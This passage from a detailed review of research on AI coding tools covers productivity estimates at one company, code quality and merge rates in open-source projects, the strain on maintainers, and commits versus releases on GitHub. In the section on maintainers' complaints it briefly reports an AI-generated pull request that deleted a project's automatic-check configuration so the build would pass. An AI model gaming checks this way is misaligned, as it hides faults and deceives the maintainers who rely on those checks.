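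Staggered adoption helps separate the effect of AI from the effects of events across the whole company. Suppose one developer starts using Claude Code in August and another in November, and the company has a drive to clear old bugs in August. The drive raises both developers' output that month, so subtracting one developer's change from the other's removes its effect but keeps any extra rise for the developer who has just started using Claude Code. If both had started in August, we couldn't separate the tool's effect from the drive's. He and colleagues similarly can't isolate the effect of the order, because everyone received it at once.

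Their main model, slightly simplified, is:

log *y* = *a* + *m* + *β*₁ · Adopted + *β*₂ · log(1 + *L*)

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month. *Adopted* is 1 in months when the developer used Cursor or Claude Code and 0 otherwise. *L* is the number of lines AI had written for the developer up to the previous month. The constant *a* differs for each developer and controls for lasting differences between people. The constant *m* differs for each month and controls for whatever affected everyone that month.

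He and colleagues estimate *β*₁ at 0.11, so developers opened about 12% more pull requests once they started using AI. They estimate *β*₂ at 0.025, so each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written lines went with about 1.7% more pull requests. Developers went from no AI-written lines to tens of thousands, which is many doublings, so by April 2026 accumulated use added about 0.27 to the logarithm, a further 31%. The two parts add up to 0.38, which multiplies output by 1.46.

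This 1.46 is much lower than the raw 2.09 because output also rose in early 2026 for developers in general, whether or not they had recently taken up AI. The monthly constants remove that shared rise, but AI may well have caused some of it, through better models, automated reviewers or AI tools that the company's logs didn't record. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did.

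The true effect could be below the lower end of that range, which treats all of the 1.46 as an effect of AI. The 12% jump is better supported. In the months before developers adopted AI, their output had not been rising relative to their colleagues', so they probably didn't adopt it during an upswing, although some may have adopted it just as one began.

The larger part, the gain from accumulated use, could partly reflect reverse causation, since productive developers ship more code and therefore accumulate more AI-written lines. Developers in the top quarter of AI use opened about three times as many pull requests after adopting it, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. This pattern would appear whether AI made developers more productive or productive developers used more AI.

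Across all adopters, output was 1.32 times its expected level three months after adoption, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. That overall increase is small, and gains should grow with time if practice makes developers better with the tools. The amount a developer used AI predicted output better than the number of months they had been using it. The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that METR's participants would have sped up with a few more months of practice.

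In staggered designs, developers who adopted early later serve as part of the comparison group for those who adopt late. If AI is still raising the early adopters' output, subtracting their growth distorts the estimate. He and colleagues therefore also tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI. The Callaway–Sant'Anna method does this directly, and the Borusyak method uses data from those people to predict what each adopter would have done without AI.

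| Method | Log points | Output after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| One shift for everyone after the order | +0.354 | 1.42 times |
| A separate constant for each month | +0.201 | 1.22 times |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | +0.162 (not significant) | 1.18 times |
| Borusyak | +0.132 (*p* < 0.10) | 1.14 times |

In all these estimates, adoption counts as a single step and the result is an average over the months that followed. The 1.46 figure applies to the heavy usage of April 2026, so the estimates aren't directly comparable with it, but they show how much the results depend on the choice of comparison group.

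He and colleagues argue that the two lowest estimates are too low. By early 2026 almost everyone had adopted AI, so these methods relied on a small group of holdouts whose output was also rising. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the AI logs, 36 were not really holdouts, because they had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as made with AI. Reclassifying them as adopters and correcting some adoption dates in the same way raised the estimate in the table's top row from 0.354 to 0.410.

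This defence is reasonable, but a shrinking comparison group makes the true effect harder to determine, whatever its size. AI very likely raised the number of pull requests at this company. The 1.46 figure is conservative compared with 2.09, but a reader who prefers the newer methods could defend an average effect under 20%.

### Whether the target spoiled the measure

A measure can become unreliable when it is used as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a company judges its engineers by their number of pull requests, they can split one change into two or choose easy work. The monthly constants correct the 1.46 figure for some of this. If everyone began splitting their work after the June order, the increase would be part of the shared rise and would inflate only the 2.09 figure. But if engineers began splitting their work more when they started using AI, both figures would be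 too high.

He and colleagues found little sign that engineers were splitting work into smaller pull requests. Soon after the order, when engineers reacting to pressure should have changed their behaviour, output rose only about 10% beyond what AI adoption explained. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

The size test is less convincing because AI writes less concisely than people do. Suppose a feature used to take one pull request of 40 lines. If an AI writes it in 120 lines and the engineer splits them into two pull requests of 60 lines each, the count doubles and the average size grows by half, but the company still has one feature. He and colleagues note that wordier code might partly explain the larger pull requests they found, a problem that also affected METR's estimates from lines of code. In their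 model with monthly constants, starting to use AI raised the number of pull requests by about 15% but changed lines by only about 6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The added work was not mostly routine. In a less strict version of the model, the estimated increase in pull requests at April 2026 usage levels is 1.8 times overall, with new features up 2.1 times, bug fixes 2.6 times and maintenance 1.9 times. However, the pull requests were classified by their titles and branch names, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. This method could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests, against 63% of the others, so some of the apparent growth in features and fixes may just reflect better labelling. The growth in bug fixes is also not clearly good news, since some of the bugs may have come from the AI's own code.

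Longer hours account for some of the gain. The average developer went from 14.1 active days a month to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. In the less strict model, the extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain by April 2026 and about a third of the initial jump. In the model with monthly constants, they explain about half of the initial jump. These shares are upper limits because the timestamp on an additional pull request can itself make a day count as active.

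Together, the tests make it unlikely that engineers doubled the count mainly by gaming it, but they don't measure what the extra code accomplished. The data did not include the company's issue tracker or release records, and Demirer and colleagues found that large gains in commits on GitHub came with much smaller gains in releases.

### Older code, seniority and the cost of tokens

AI adoption raised the number of pull requests by 44% in repositories (the separate stores in which a company keeps its code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. The difference was statistically significant, and it fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% in mature projects. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

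Seniority mattered less. The estimated gain was 27% for the most junior engineers and 38% to 42% across the senior ranks, but these differences could easily have arisen by chance. So although Sarkar found that experienced developers accept more agent code, there is no clear sign here that their output rises more. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because many had written little code before and AI let them contribute again.

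He and colleagues also looked for jumps after Anthropic released new models in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The advantage of developers who used AI over non-users did not grow significantly after any release. This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use after the last release, and the monthly constants would absorb improvements that reached everyone.

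Spending on AI grew far faster than output. Providers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.7, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. Part of this increase reflects a switch from Cursor to Claude Code. Developers were still using Cursor in July, the first month with Claude Code records, and the figures exclude what the company paid for Cursor.

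Token spending is still modest next to engineers' pay. In April 2026, about 44 pull requests cost $856 in tokens, or roughly $19 each. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of those 44 were additional, at about $61 each. METR paid participants in its first trial more than that for half an hour. These figures exclude the time engineers spent directing the AI and the time their colleagues spent on review, which may well cost more than the tokens.

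The company had unlimited tool budgets, many new repositories and leaders who pushed hard for AI. Few companies had such favourable conditions in 2025, so He and colleagues advise reading their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### Code review as the bottleneck

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 from early 2025 to April 2026, partly because it had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

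The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The other human reviews were approvals without comments.

Percentages don't show how much the volume of pull requests grew, so the following table uses 100 pull requests for the earlier period and 310 for the later one.

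| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The company's reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that went through with no human review rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

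A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, and an AI reviewer may already have caught the obvious mistakes. But engineers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, and an automated review doesn't teach them that. If these approvals are a formality, the company may end up with a lot of code that only its author has read, or that perhaps nobody has read if an agent wrote it.

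Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that those the company labelled as made with AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. These pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. We would expect more rounds if they had been full of bugs, so the delay is probably because reviewers needed longer to deal with them. The labelled changes may also have been harder in ways the size adjustment misses.

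Delays across the company got worse during 2025 and then eased. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests fell further because more of them skipped commented human review, which was the main reason the company's delays eased.

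Other companies may also be using AI more for code review, but the evidence is limited. Melas-Kyriazi reports that requests about code review grew 51% between July 2025 and March 2026 at 500 companies using Cursor. Messages of all kinds grew 44% per user over the same period, so review's share of AI use rose only slightly.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were busier overall. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%.

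These results are reassuring, but many kinds of damage would not show up in revert rates. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change that caused it, and with less human review, faults may take longer to surface. Revert rates also don't measure whether code that works today will be hard to change in two years. Sarkar's six months of stable revert rates have the same limitation. He and his colleagues had no records of outages or customer-reported defects, which would better test whether the company could safely do with less human review.

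## Speed, code quality and rejected work in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and its full history, so researchers can check how the code changes after a project adopts AI. They can also see the work a project rejected, which companies rarely make public. Agents look less productive in both records than in counts of merged pull requests at companies.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

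In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for the configuration files in which developers give Cursor standing instructions. They dated each project's adoption of Cursor from the first commit that touched such a file. To leave out toy projects, they required at least 10 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. This left 806 mostly small projects, with a median of three contributors. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

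Many of these projects adopted Cursor before February 2025, when its agent became the default, so they probably started with an earlier feature that edited several files on request. The researchers found similar results when they separately analysed projects that adopted Cursor before and after the agent's release.

He, Miller and colleagues estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its longer history. To reduce selection effects, they matched each adopter with up to three projects that were similarly likely to adopt Cursor and had the same main programming language, but never adopted it. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects. They then used the Borusyak method to predict how each adopter's outcomes would have looked without Cursor.

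In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month they made about 15% more commits, and after that neither measure was significantly higher than predicted. Averaged over all months after adoption, adopters added 29% more lines and made 3% more commits, but the increase in commits was too small to distinguish from zero.

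The decline in quality lasted longer. The researchers ran each project through SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it. It warns of possible bugs, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. It also scores how hard the code is to follow, so that a condition nested inside two loops adds more to the score than a condition standing alone. After adoption, warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, which doesn't match its results table.)

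Some of this is due to project growth. Both measures are totals for the whole project, so adding a lot of code usually adds warnings even if the new code is as good as the old. In a separate model that accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. So Cursor users' code probably had about as many warnings as other code written at the same pace, but it was somewhat harder to follow.

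### Whether worse code caused the slowdown

He, Miller and colleagues argue that the extra code made the projects harder to work on, which then slowed them down. The timing fits, since the speedup disappeared while complexity and warnings stayed high, but that doesn't prove one caused the other. They therefore tested whether projects with more complex code add fewer lines the following month, using a model that can be simplified to:

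log *L*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ* · log *L*ₜ + *β* · Cursor + *γ* · log *C*ₜ + controls

*L* is the number of lines added in a month, *C* is the complexity of the code, and *Cursor* is 1 after a project adopts Cursor and 0 before. The controls include project size, lasting differences between projects, and events that affected every project in the same month.

Complexity can affect speed, and a productive month also adds complexity. To separate the two effects, the researchers predicted each month's complexity from its values two and three months earlier and used only the predicted part to estimate complexity's effect on output. This works if those older values affect later output only through the factors in the model. For instance, that assumption could fail if a project's complexity peaks just as its main features are finished, leaving less to add.

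They estimate *γ* at −0.718, so complexity does seem to slow projects down. They estimate *β* at 1.044, which means that Cursor multiplied the lines added by *e*^1.044 ≈ 2.84 when complexity stayed the same. We can use these two numbers to check whether the rise in complexity was large enough to explain the slowdown:

1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78

According to the model, the observed 42% rise in complexity should have cut the lines added by about 22%, from 2.84 to about 2.2 times what adopters would have added without Cursor. In fact, they were back near their old pace. Complexity would have had to reach about 4.3 times its old level to cancel the gain. By the same calculation, the rise in warnings should have cut the lines added by only about 14%.

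The researchers conclude that lower quality is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. Their other explanation is that developers were excited at first, then became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. As evidence, they report that the speedup persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration. This evidence is weak because editing a configuration file requires a commit, so those months were active by definition.

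Some of the first month's gain may also have come from projects that adopted Cursor just as a busy period began, and matching projects on their previous six months can't correct for that. The study is therefore good evidence that the surge of code was short-lived, but weaker evidence about why it ended.

### Agents in projects that already used AI editors

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used similar methods to study agents that submit whole pull requests. They dated each project's adoption to its first pull request from an agent, most often between April and July 2025. They separated 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor (IDE) from 117 that had used one, such as Cursor or Copilot, before adopting an agent.

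The table compares their average effects with those from the Cursor study.

| Measure | Adopted Cursor (806 projects) | Agent as first visible AI tool (401) | Agent after an AI editor (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

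The researchers detected no lasting gain in speed in projects that already used an AI editor. Commits in these projects rose 16–28% in the first months, then fell to about 35% below the predicted level by the sixth month. Projects new to AI gained much more, and six months later they were still adding more lines of code than predicted.

Agents may still help people who already have an AI editor. The second group was small, with only 73 comparison projects. The 95% confidence interval for the change in its commits, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about −14% to +23%, so a useful gain is possible. Its projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68, and may have had stricter review. The difference between the groups might therefore reflect the kind of project as much as its earlier use of AI.

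The larger gains in the first group are also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues kept only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents. This excludes projects that tried an agent and dropped it. It also guarantees some activity after adoption, a condition the comparison projects didn't have to meet. Both effects would inflate the measured gains, and may help explain why they lasted longer than those in the Cursor study.

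The data also don't fully separate the tools. Copilot's autocomplete may leave no trace in a project, so some projects that seem new to AI had probably already used an assistant. Some of the pull requests came from Claude Code or Cursor, which developers often supervise closely, so the results are not only about asynchronous agents.

Complexity rose in both groups, as it did in the Cursor study. However, in the projects with an AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher than predicted by two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused that early difference. The paper lists such differences as a limitation of its design.

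### How often maintainers merge agents' pull requests

A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a pull request or close it without merging. Much of the research on these decisions uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. AIDev's creators identified them through agents' GitHub accounts, labels and commit signatures, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Most studies use a subset with fuller records, which covers 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459. The subset runs from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026).

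The volume has grown enormously since then. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, as Treude and Baltes (2026) note in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

The best-known merge rate comes from a separate sample of 567 pull requests from 157 projects, studied in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each pull request's description included the line that Claude Code adds by default. Developers submitted them between February and April 2025, the tool's first two months. The researchers compared them with an equal number of pull requests that the same people had submitted to the same projects without the agent.

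Maintainers merged 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those its users wrote on their own. In both groups, half of the merged pull requests were accepted within about an hour. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of those from Claude Code and 58.5% of the human ones needed no further commits. As a share of all pull requests, including rejected ones, about 46% of the agent's were merged without revision, compared with 53% of the human ones.

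This comparison is fairer than most because it holds the author and the project constant. But it covers developers working with Claude Code, who could throw away bad code before submitting anything. Watanabe and colleagues also dropped 176 pull requests because they couldn't find enough human-written ones by the same author. The remaining developers therefore all had some history with the project, and a median merge time of about an hour suggests that many were insiders.

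Agents did worse against human contributors in general. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 closed pull requests by agents in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 77% of them, compared with about 85% of human ones. The rates varied widely between agents:

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged | Estimated rate after adjusting for project |
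|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% | 84% |
| Codex | 6,057 | 90% | 74% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% | 64% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69% | 60% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% | 43% |

The last column estimates how each agent would do in a typical project. A few projects that merge hundreds of Codex pull requests can raise Codex's overall share, but the adjustment gives those projects less weight. Codex leads in one column and Claude Code in the other, and the adjusted difference between them isn't statistically significant, so these figures don't show which agent is better at programming.

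An agent's acceptance rate can vary within the same dataset depending on which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an average acceptance rate of 45% for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68%, but counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with certain licences. Pull requests that were still open probably explain part of the gap. Copilot may have had many of them, because its agent was little more than two months old when the data ended in July.

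Maintainers merge a larger share of pull requests from agents than they did from earlier bots, which mostly made fixed, automatic changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites 2021 research in which maintainers merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of human ones.

### Which pull requests fail, and why

Agents do best on small, well-defined changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found high merge rates for typo corrections, documentation, updates to outside software that a project depends on, and changes to the scripts that test and build it. They found lower rates for new functions and for work that connects a program to a language model. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* reports that projects accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes, and that they accepted maintenance work in general more often than features or bug fixes.

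Maintainers rejected 46% of the 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code covered in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026). The paper doesn't cover Codex, whose pull requests maintainers merge more often. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that, across all five agents, unmerged pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones.

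In one case from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, a developer on a project called Kiln wrote that Codex had done "a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", especially in the user interface. The developer closed the pull request after about five weeks because the feature was still incomplete. An earlier Codex change to the project's test settings was merged within about a day.

It is hard to tell how many rejections are the agent's fault, because maintainers often don't explain them. Watanabe and colleagues read the discussions of all 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests in their sample and found no reason given for 59. The others included 11 where the team had chosen another solution, 5 where the author had only wanted to run the project's automatic tests, and 3 where the change was too large to review. Only 4 had clear technical faults. The researchers conclude that most rejections reflect the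 project's circumstances rather than flaws in the code, but many of the unexplained rejections may have been due to bad code.

A larger study, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), found more failures. The researchers closely read 717 of 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests. They attributed 35.7% of rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to constraints in the project's workflow. The other 33.1% had no visible reason. Agent failures therefore accounted for about 53% of the rejections they could explain (35.7/66.9).

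Agents' pull requests can also fail because reviewers lack time. Among rejected pull requests that researchers had labelled by hand, the main causes were abandonment by reviewers, duplicated work and failing builds or tests, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Before coding agents existed, a lack of response from the project was already the reason contributors most often gave for giving up on a pull request.

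### Why a merge rate doesn't measure productivity

A merge rate doesn't measure how much work an agent saved or how much it created. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests and maintainers merge 80 of them. Reviewing all 100 takes 50 hours, at half an hour each. If each merged change would have taken a person an hour to write, the agent saves 80 hours of writing and the project gains 30 hours overall. But with the same merge rate, the project loses 10 hours if each change would have taken only half an hour to write, because the agent then saves only 40.

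The merge rate also depends on which tasks people give to an agent. A team that uses one only to correct typos may merge nearly everything, yet benefit less than a team that merges half of the difficult features it assigns. Rejected work can also be useful, for instance if it helps a team discover that another design is better.

Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of the agent's merged pull requests needed explicit feedback or commits from a reviewer. This probably undercounts the human work, because a developer can correct an agent's code before opening the pull request. A lack of comments also doesn't show whether anyone read the code carefully. The same was true at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

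Merged code can still be bad. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor guide to the quality of the code that followed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found more reassuring results when they compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by humans and traced later bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The agents' changes caused bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most differences were not significant. Like revert rates, though, this test misses undiscovered bugs and code that has become harder to change.

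### The cost to maintainers

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to deal with the pull requests they reject as well as those they merge. An outsider can now generate a plausible change in minutes without understanding the project. Maintainers call the worst of these submissions "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI output.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as slop. They found 1,786 between July 2024 and July 2026, of which maintainers merged only 11. Most of the growth came after 2025:

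| Month opened | Pull requests marked as slop |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| November and December 2025 together | 36 |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

These figures are a lower bound, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. The labelled ones all came from 76 projects, and two of those, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python tool Click, accounted for 42%. Some of the growth may also reflect wider use of the word "slop" rather than an increase in such pull requests. Some maintainers gave no reason except that the code looked AI-generated, so a few of these pull requests may have been human work.

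Complaints about rejected pull requests are often specific. Some were meant to fix problems that never occur in practice, or took over an issue that the project had assigned to someone else. One removed the configuration for a project's automatic checks so that the build would pass. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours. Each one may therefore take little time, but maintainers can't know that until they look at it.

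A wider study of 294 projects, which Raskin and colleagues summarize, found that the projects received more pull requests in 2025 but merged a smaller share of them. That share fell further for one-time contributors than for others. A rise in low-quality AI submissions could explain this, although reviewers with more to read might also have rejected good work.

Some projects have since restricted contributions. According to Treude and Baltes, the terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. The web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. The programming language Rust requires contributors to disclose code generated by a language model, and LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programming languages, bans agents that act without human approval. The repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also no longer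 accepts code from outsiders.

These restrictions protect reviewers' time but make it harder for newcomers to learn a project and earn its maintainers' trust. They will also complicate later research, because projects that close themselves to pull requests disappear from new datasets. If the most overwhelmed projects leave, merge rates could rise without any improvement in agents' work.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, tried to measure the workload of a project's most active developers. Their data run from July 2020 to July 2022, so the study covers Copilot's autocomplete, not agents. Copilot's first preview, in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages, so they compared contributors to Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with contributors to those in other languages, such as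 C++ and Java.

After the preview began, contributors who had been in the top quarter by number of commits made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Those who had been in the bottom quarter made 43.5% more commits. Each pull request also needed about 2.4% more follow-up commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code, which then took up experts' time.

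The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, and in their main model the rise in reviews is only weakly significant (*p* < 0.10). The same model shows no significant fall in the number of pull requests opened by the most active contributors, so they may have made fewer but larger commits. People who were unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, whatever tools they use. The main model has no separate term for changes among the most active contributors in the other languages, so its estimate of Copilot's effect may include some of this ordinary decline.

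By the paper's estimate, the most active contributors each did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year. Extra reviewing could explain the whole fall in commits only if each extra review displaced about 16 of them, so most of the fall probably had another cause.

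## From written code to released software on GitHub

Merged code reaches users only when someone publishes it. Demirer and colleagues measured GitHub developers' output at every stage from lines of code to releases, using data from 2022 to 2026. They estimate that autocomplete, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. About a third of the release gain comes from autocomplete, which developers have had since 2022. The gain from the agents that spread in 2025 is therefore closer to 20%, and total releases probably rose by less than that.

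### How the study matched developers

The researchers determined when developers adopted each tool mainly from traces in public code, such as a developer's first commit to a Claude Code configuration file or first pull request from an asynchronous agent. They used confidential Microsoft records for autocomplete and GitHub's synchronous agent.

The researchers used a matched event study, which lines adopters up by the week they started using a tool. They matched each adopter with the developer who was active at the same time of year twelve months earlier and whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. Because of the one-year gap, private use of AI is unlikely to distort the comparison. The gap also cancels out seasonal changes such as holidays.

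The effect is the adopter's weekly output relative to their earlier average, minus the same ratio for the match. Suppose an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 11, while the match goes from 4 to 4.4. The estimated effect is:

11/5 − 4.4/4 = 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, or 110%

In the 11 weeks before adoption, the output of adopters and their matches moved in parallel at every stage. Commits then jumped in the first week, by 259% for synchronous agents, probably because people were trying out the tool or starting something new. The researchers therefore prefer the average for weeks 21 to 30. Their analysis stops in early February 2026, so that average comes from people who had adopted an agent by about early September 2025. They also drop developers after their last recorded commit, so the results describe people who kept coding.

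To see how much of the gain might come from people adopting tools when they are busy, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two tools that have no AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Both showed large early jumps in commits that mostly faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which could easily be chance, and 23% higher for Docker. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% gain for synchronous agents leaves 86%.

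Autocomplete raised commits by an estimated 36%, and earlier field experiments with Copilot's autocomplete found a productivity gain of about 26%. These figures are close enough to suggest that the estimation method isn't wildly wrong, but there is no such experiment to check the much larger estimates for agents.

### The effect on commits

The headline figures of 40%, 140% and 180% are running totals. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, synchronous agents by 109% and asynchronous agents by 34%, each relative to the adopters' original output. Together, these increases bring output to 2.79 times its original level.

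Asynchronous agents account for little of this. They appear to add 14% to what developers already produced with the other tools (2.79/2.45 ≈ 1.14), or 17% if calculated from the rounded totals (2.8/2.4 ≈ 1.17).

To separate the two kinds of agent, the researchers counted commits inside an asynchronous agent's pull requests as its contribution and credited any rise in the developer's other commits to synchronous agents. This split is imperfect because a developer who hands an asynchronous agent work they would otherwise have done makes fewer commits of their own, which lowers the estimated contribution of synchronous agents.

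The running total also combines results from different groups of people, those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and those who adopted agents in 2025. Many in the second group had probably used autocomplete already. If so, the gains should be multiplied rather than added, which gives 1.36 × 2.43 ≈ 3.3 times the original commits instead of 2.8. Multiplying barely changes the figure for releases, from 1.30 to 1.33 times the original, so the contrast between commits and releases would be slightly larger.

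Excluding commits in asynchronous agents' pull requests, commits rose 199% among Claude Code adopters, 94% among Codex adopters and 43% among users of GitHub's synchronous agent. These differences may reflect who chose each tool. For example, Claude Code runs from a command line, which probably attracted more skilled developers.

Better models also seem to have increased commits. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November. Autocomplete users showed no such rise in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output didn't see a jump either, but it had few non-users left for comparison.

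### From commits to releases

The table shows the estimated gains at each stage for weeks 21 to 30. The last column adds them up.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
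| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

"Projects" here means the number of projects a developer commits code to in a week, so the 50% increase doesn't mean that developers started or finished 50% more projects.

Wordier code probably explains part of the fall from 17.3 to 2.8, but not why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall, which suggests that developers had not switched to smaller, more frequent commits.

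The release figure of 1.3 combines only autocomplete and synchronous agents. Asynchronous agents can't publish a release themselves, as Eastwood also explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. They might still help a person publish one sooner, but releases belong to a whole project, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of a release was due to the agent. The 20% estimate for synchronous agents may already include some of that help, because it covers people who used both kinds. Leaving asynchronous agents out of the commit total as well makes the comparison fairer, but the gap is still large, with 2.45 times the commits and only 1.3 times the releases.

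The release estimates also cover only the minority of developers whose projects had published releases shortly before adoption. These developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less from AI at every stage, so the difference in sample may explain some of the apparent decline in gains from written code to releases. The estimates could also miss a benefit, because they leave out anyone whom an agent helped to publish a first release.

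A developer's release count can also rise just because they work on more projects. For each week, the researchers took all the projects to which a developer had committed code in the past 12 weeks and counted how many published a release. A developer who contributes to four projects that each publish a release every four weeks would average one release a week. If an agent gives them time to contribute to a fifth project on the same schedule, their count rises by 25%, even if no project publishes more often. Developers who adopted synchronous agents worked on 26% more projects a week, which could explain the whole 20% rise in releases.

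The increase was also uneven across tools. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code and 38% among adopters of GitHub's asynchronous agent. They barely changed among adopters of Codex (+0.2%) and GitHub's synchronous agent (+1.3%), although both groups made far more commits. These estimates are imprecise, particularly for the synchronous agent, but they are a reason not to treat 20% as a general effect of coding agents.

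The Docker comparison weakens the result further. Docker adopters' releases rose by 12%, and subtracting that rise leaves a gain of only about 8% in releases, compared with 86% in commits after the same adjustment. The combined standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true gain in releases could be zero. This calculation is pessimistic because Docker itself may help people publish software. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence that agents raised commits than that they raised releases.

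### The most active developers

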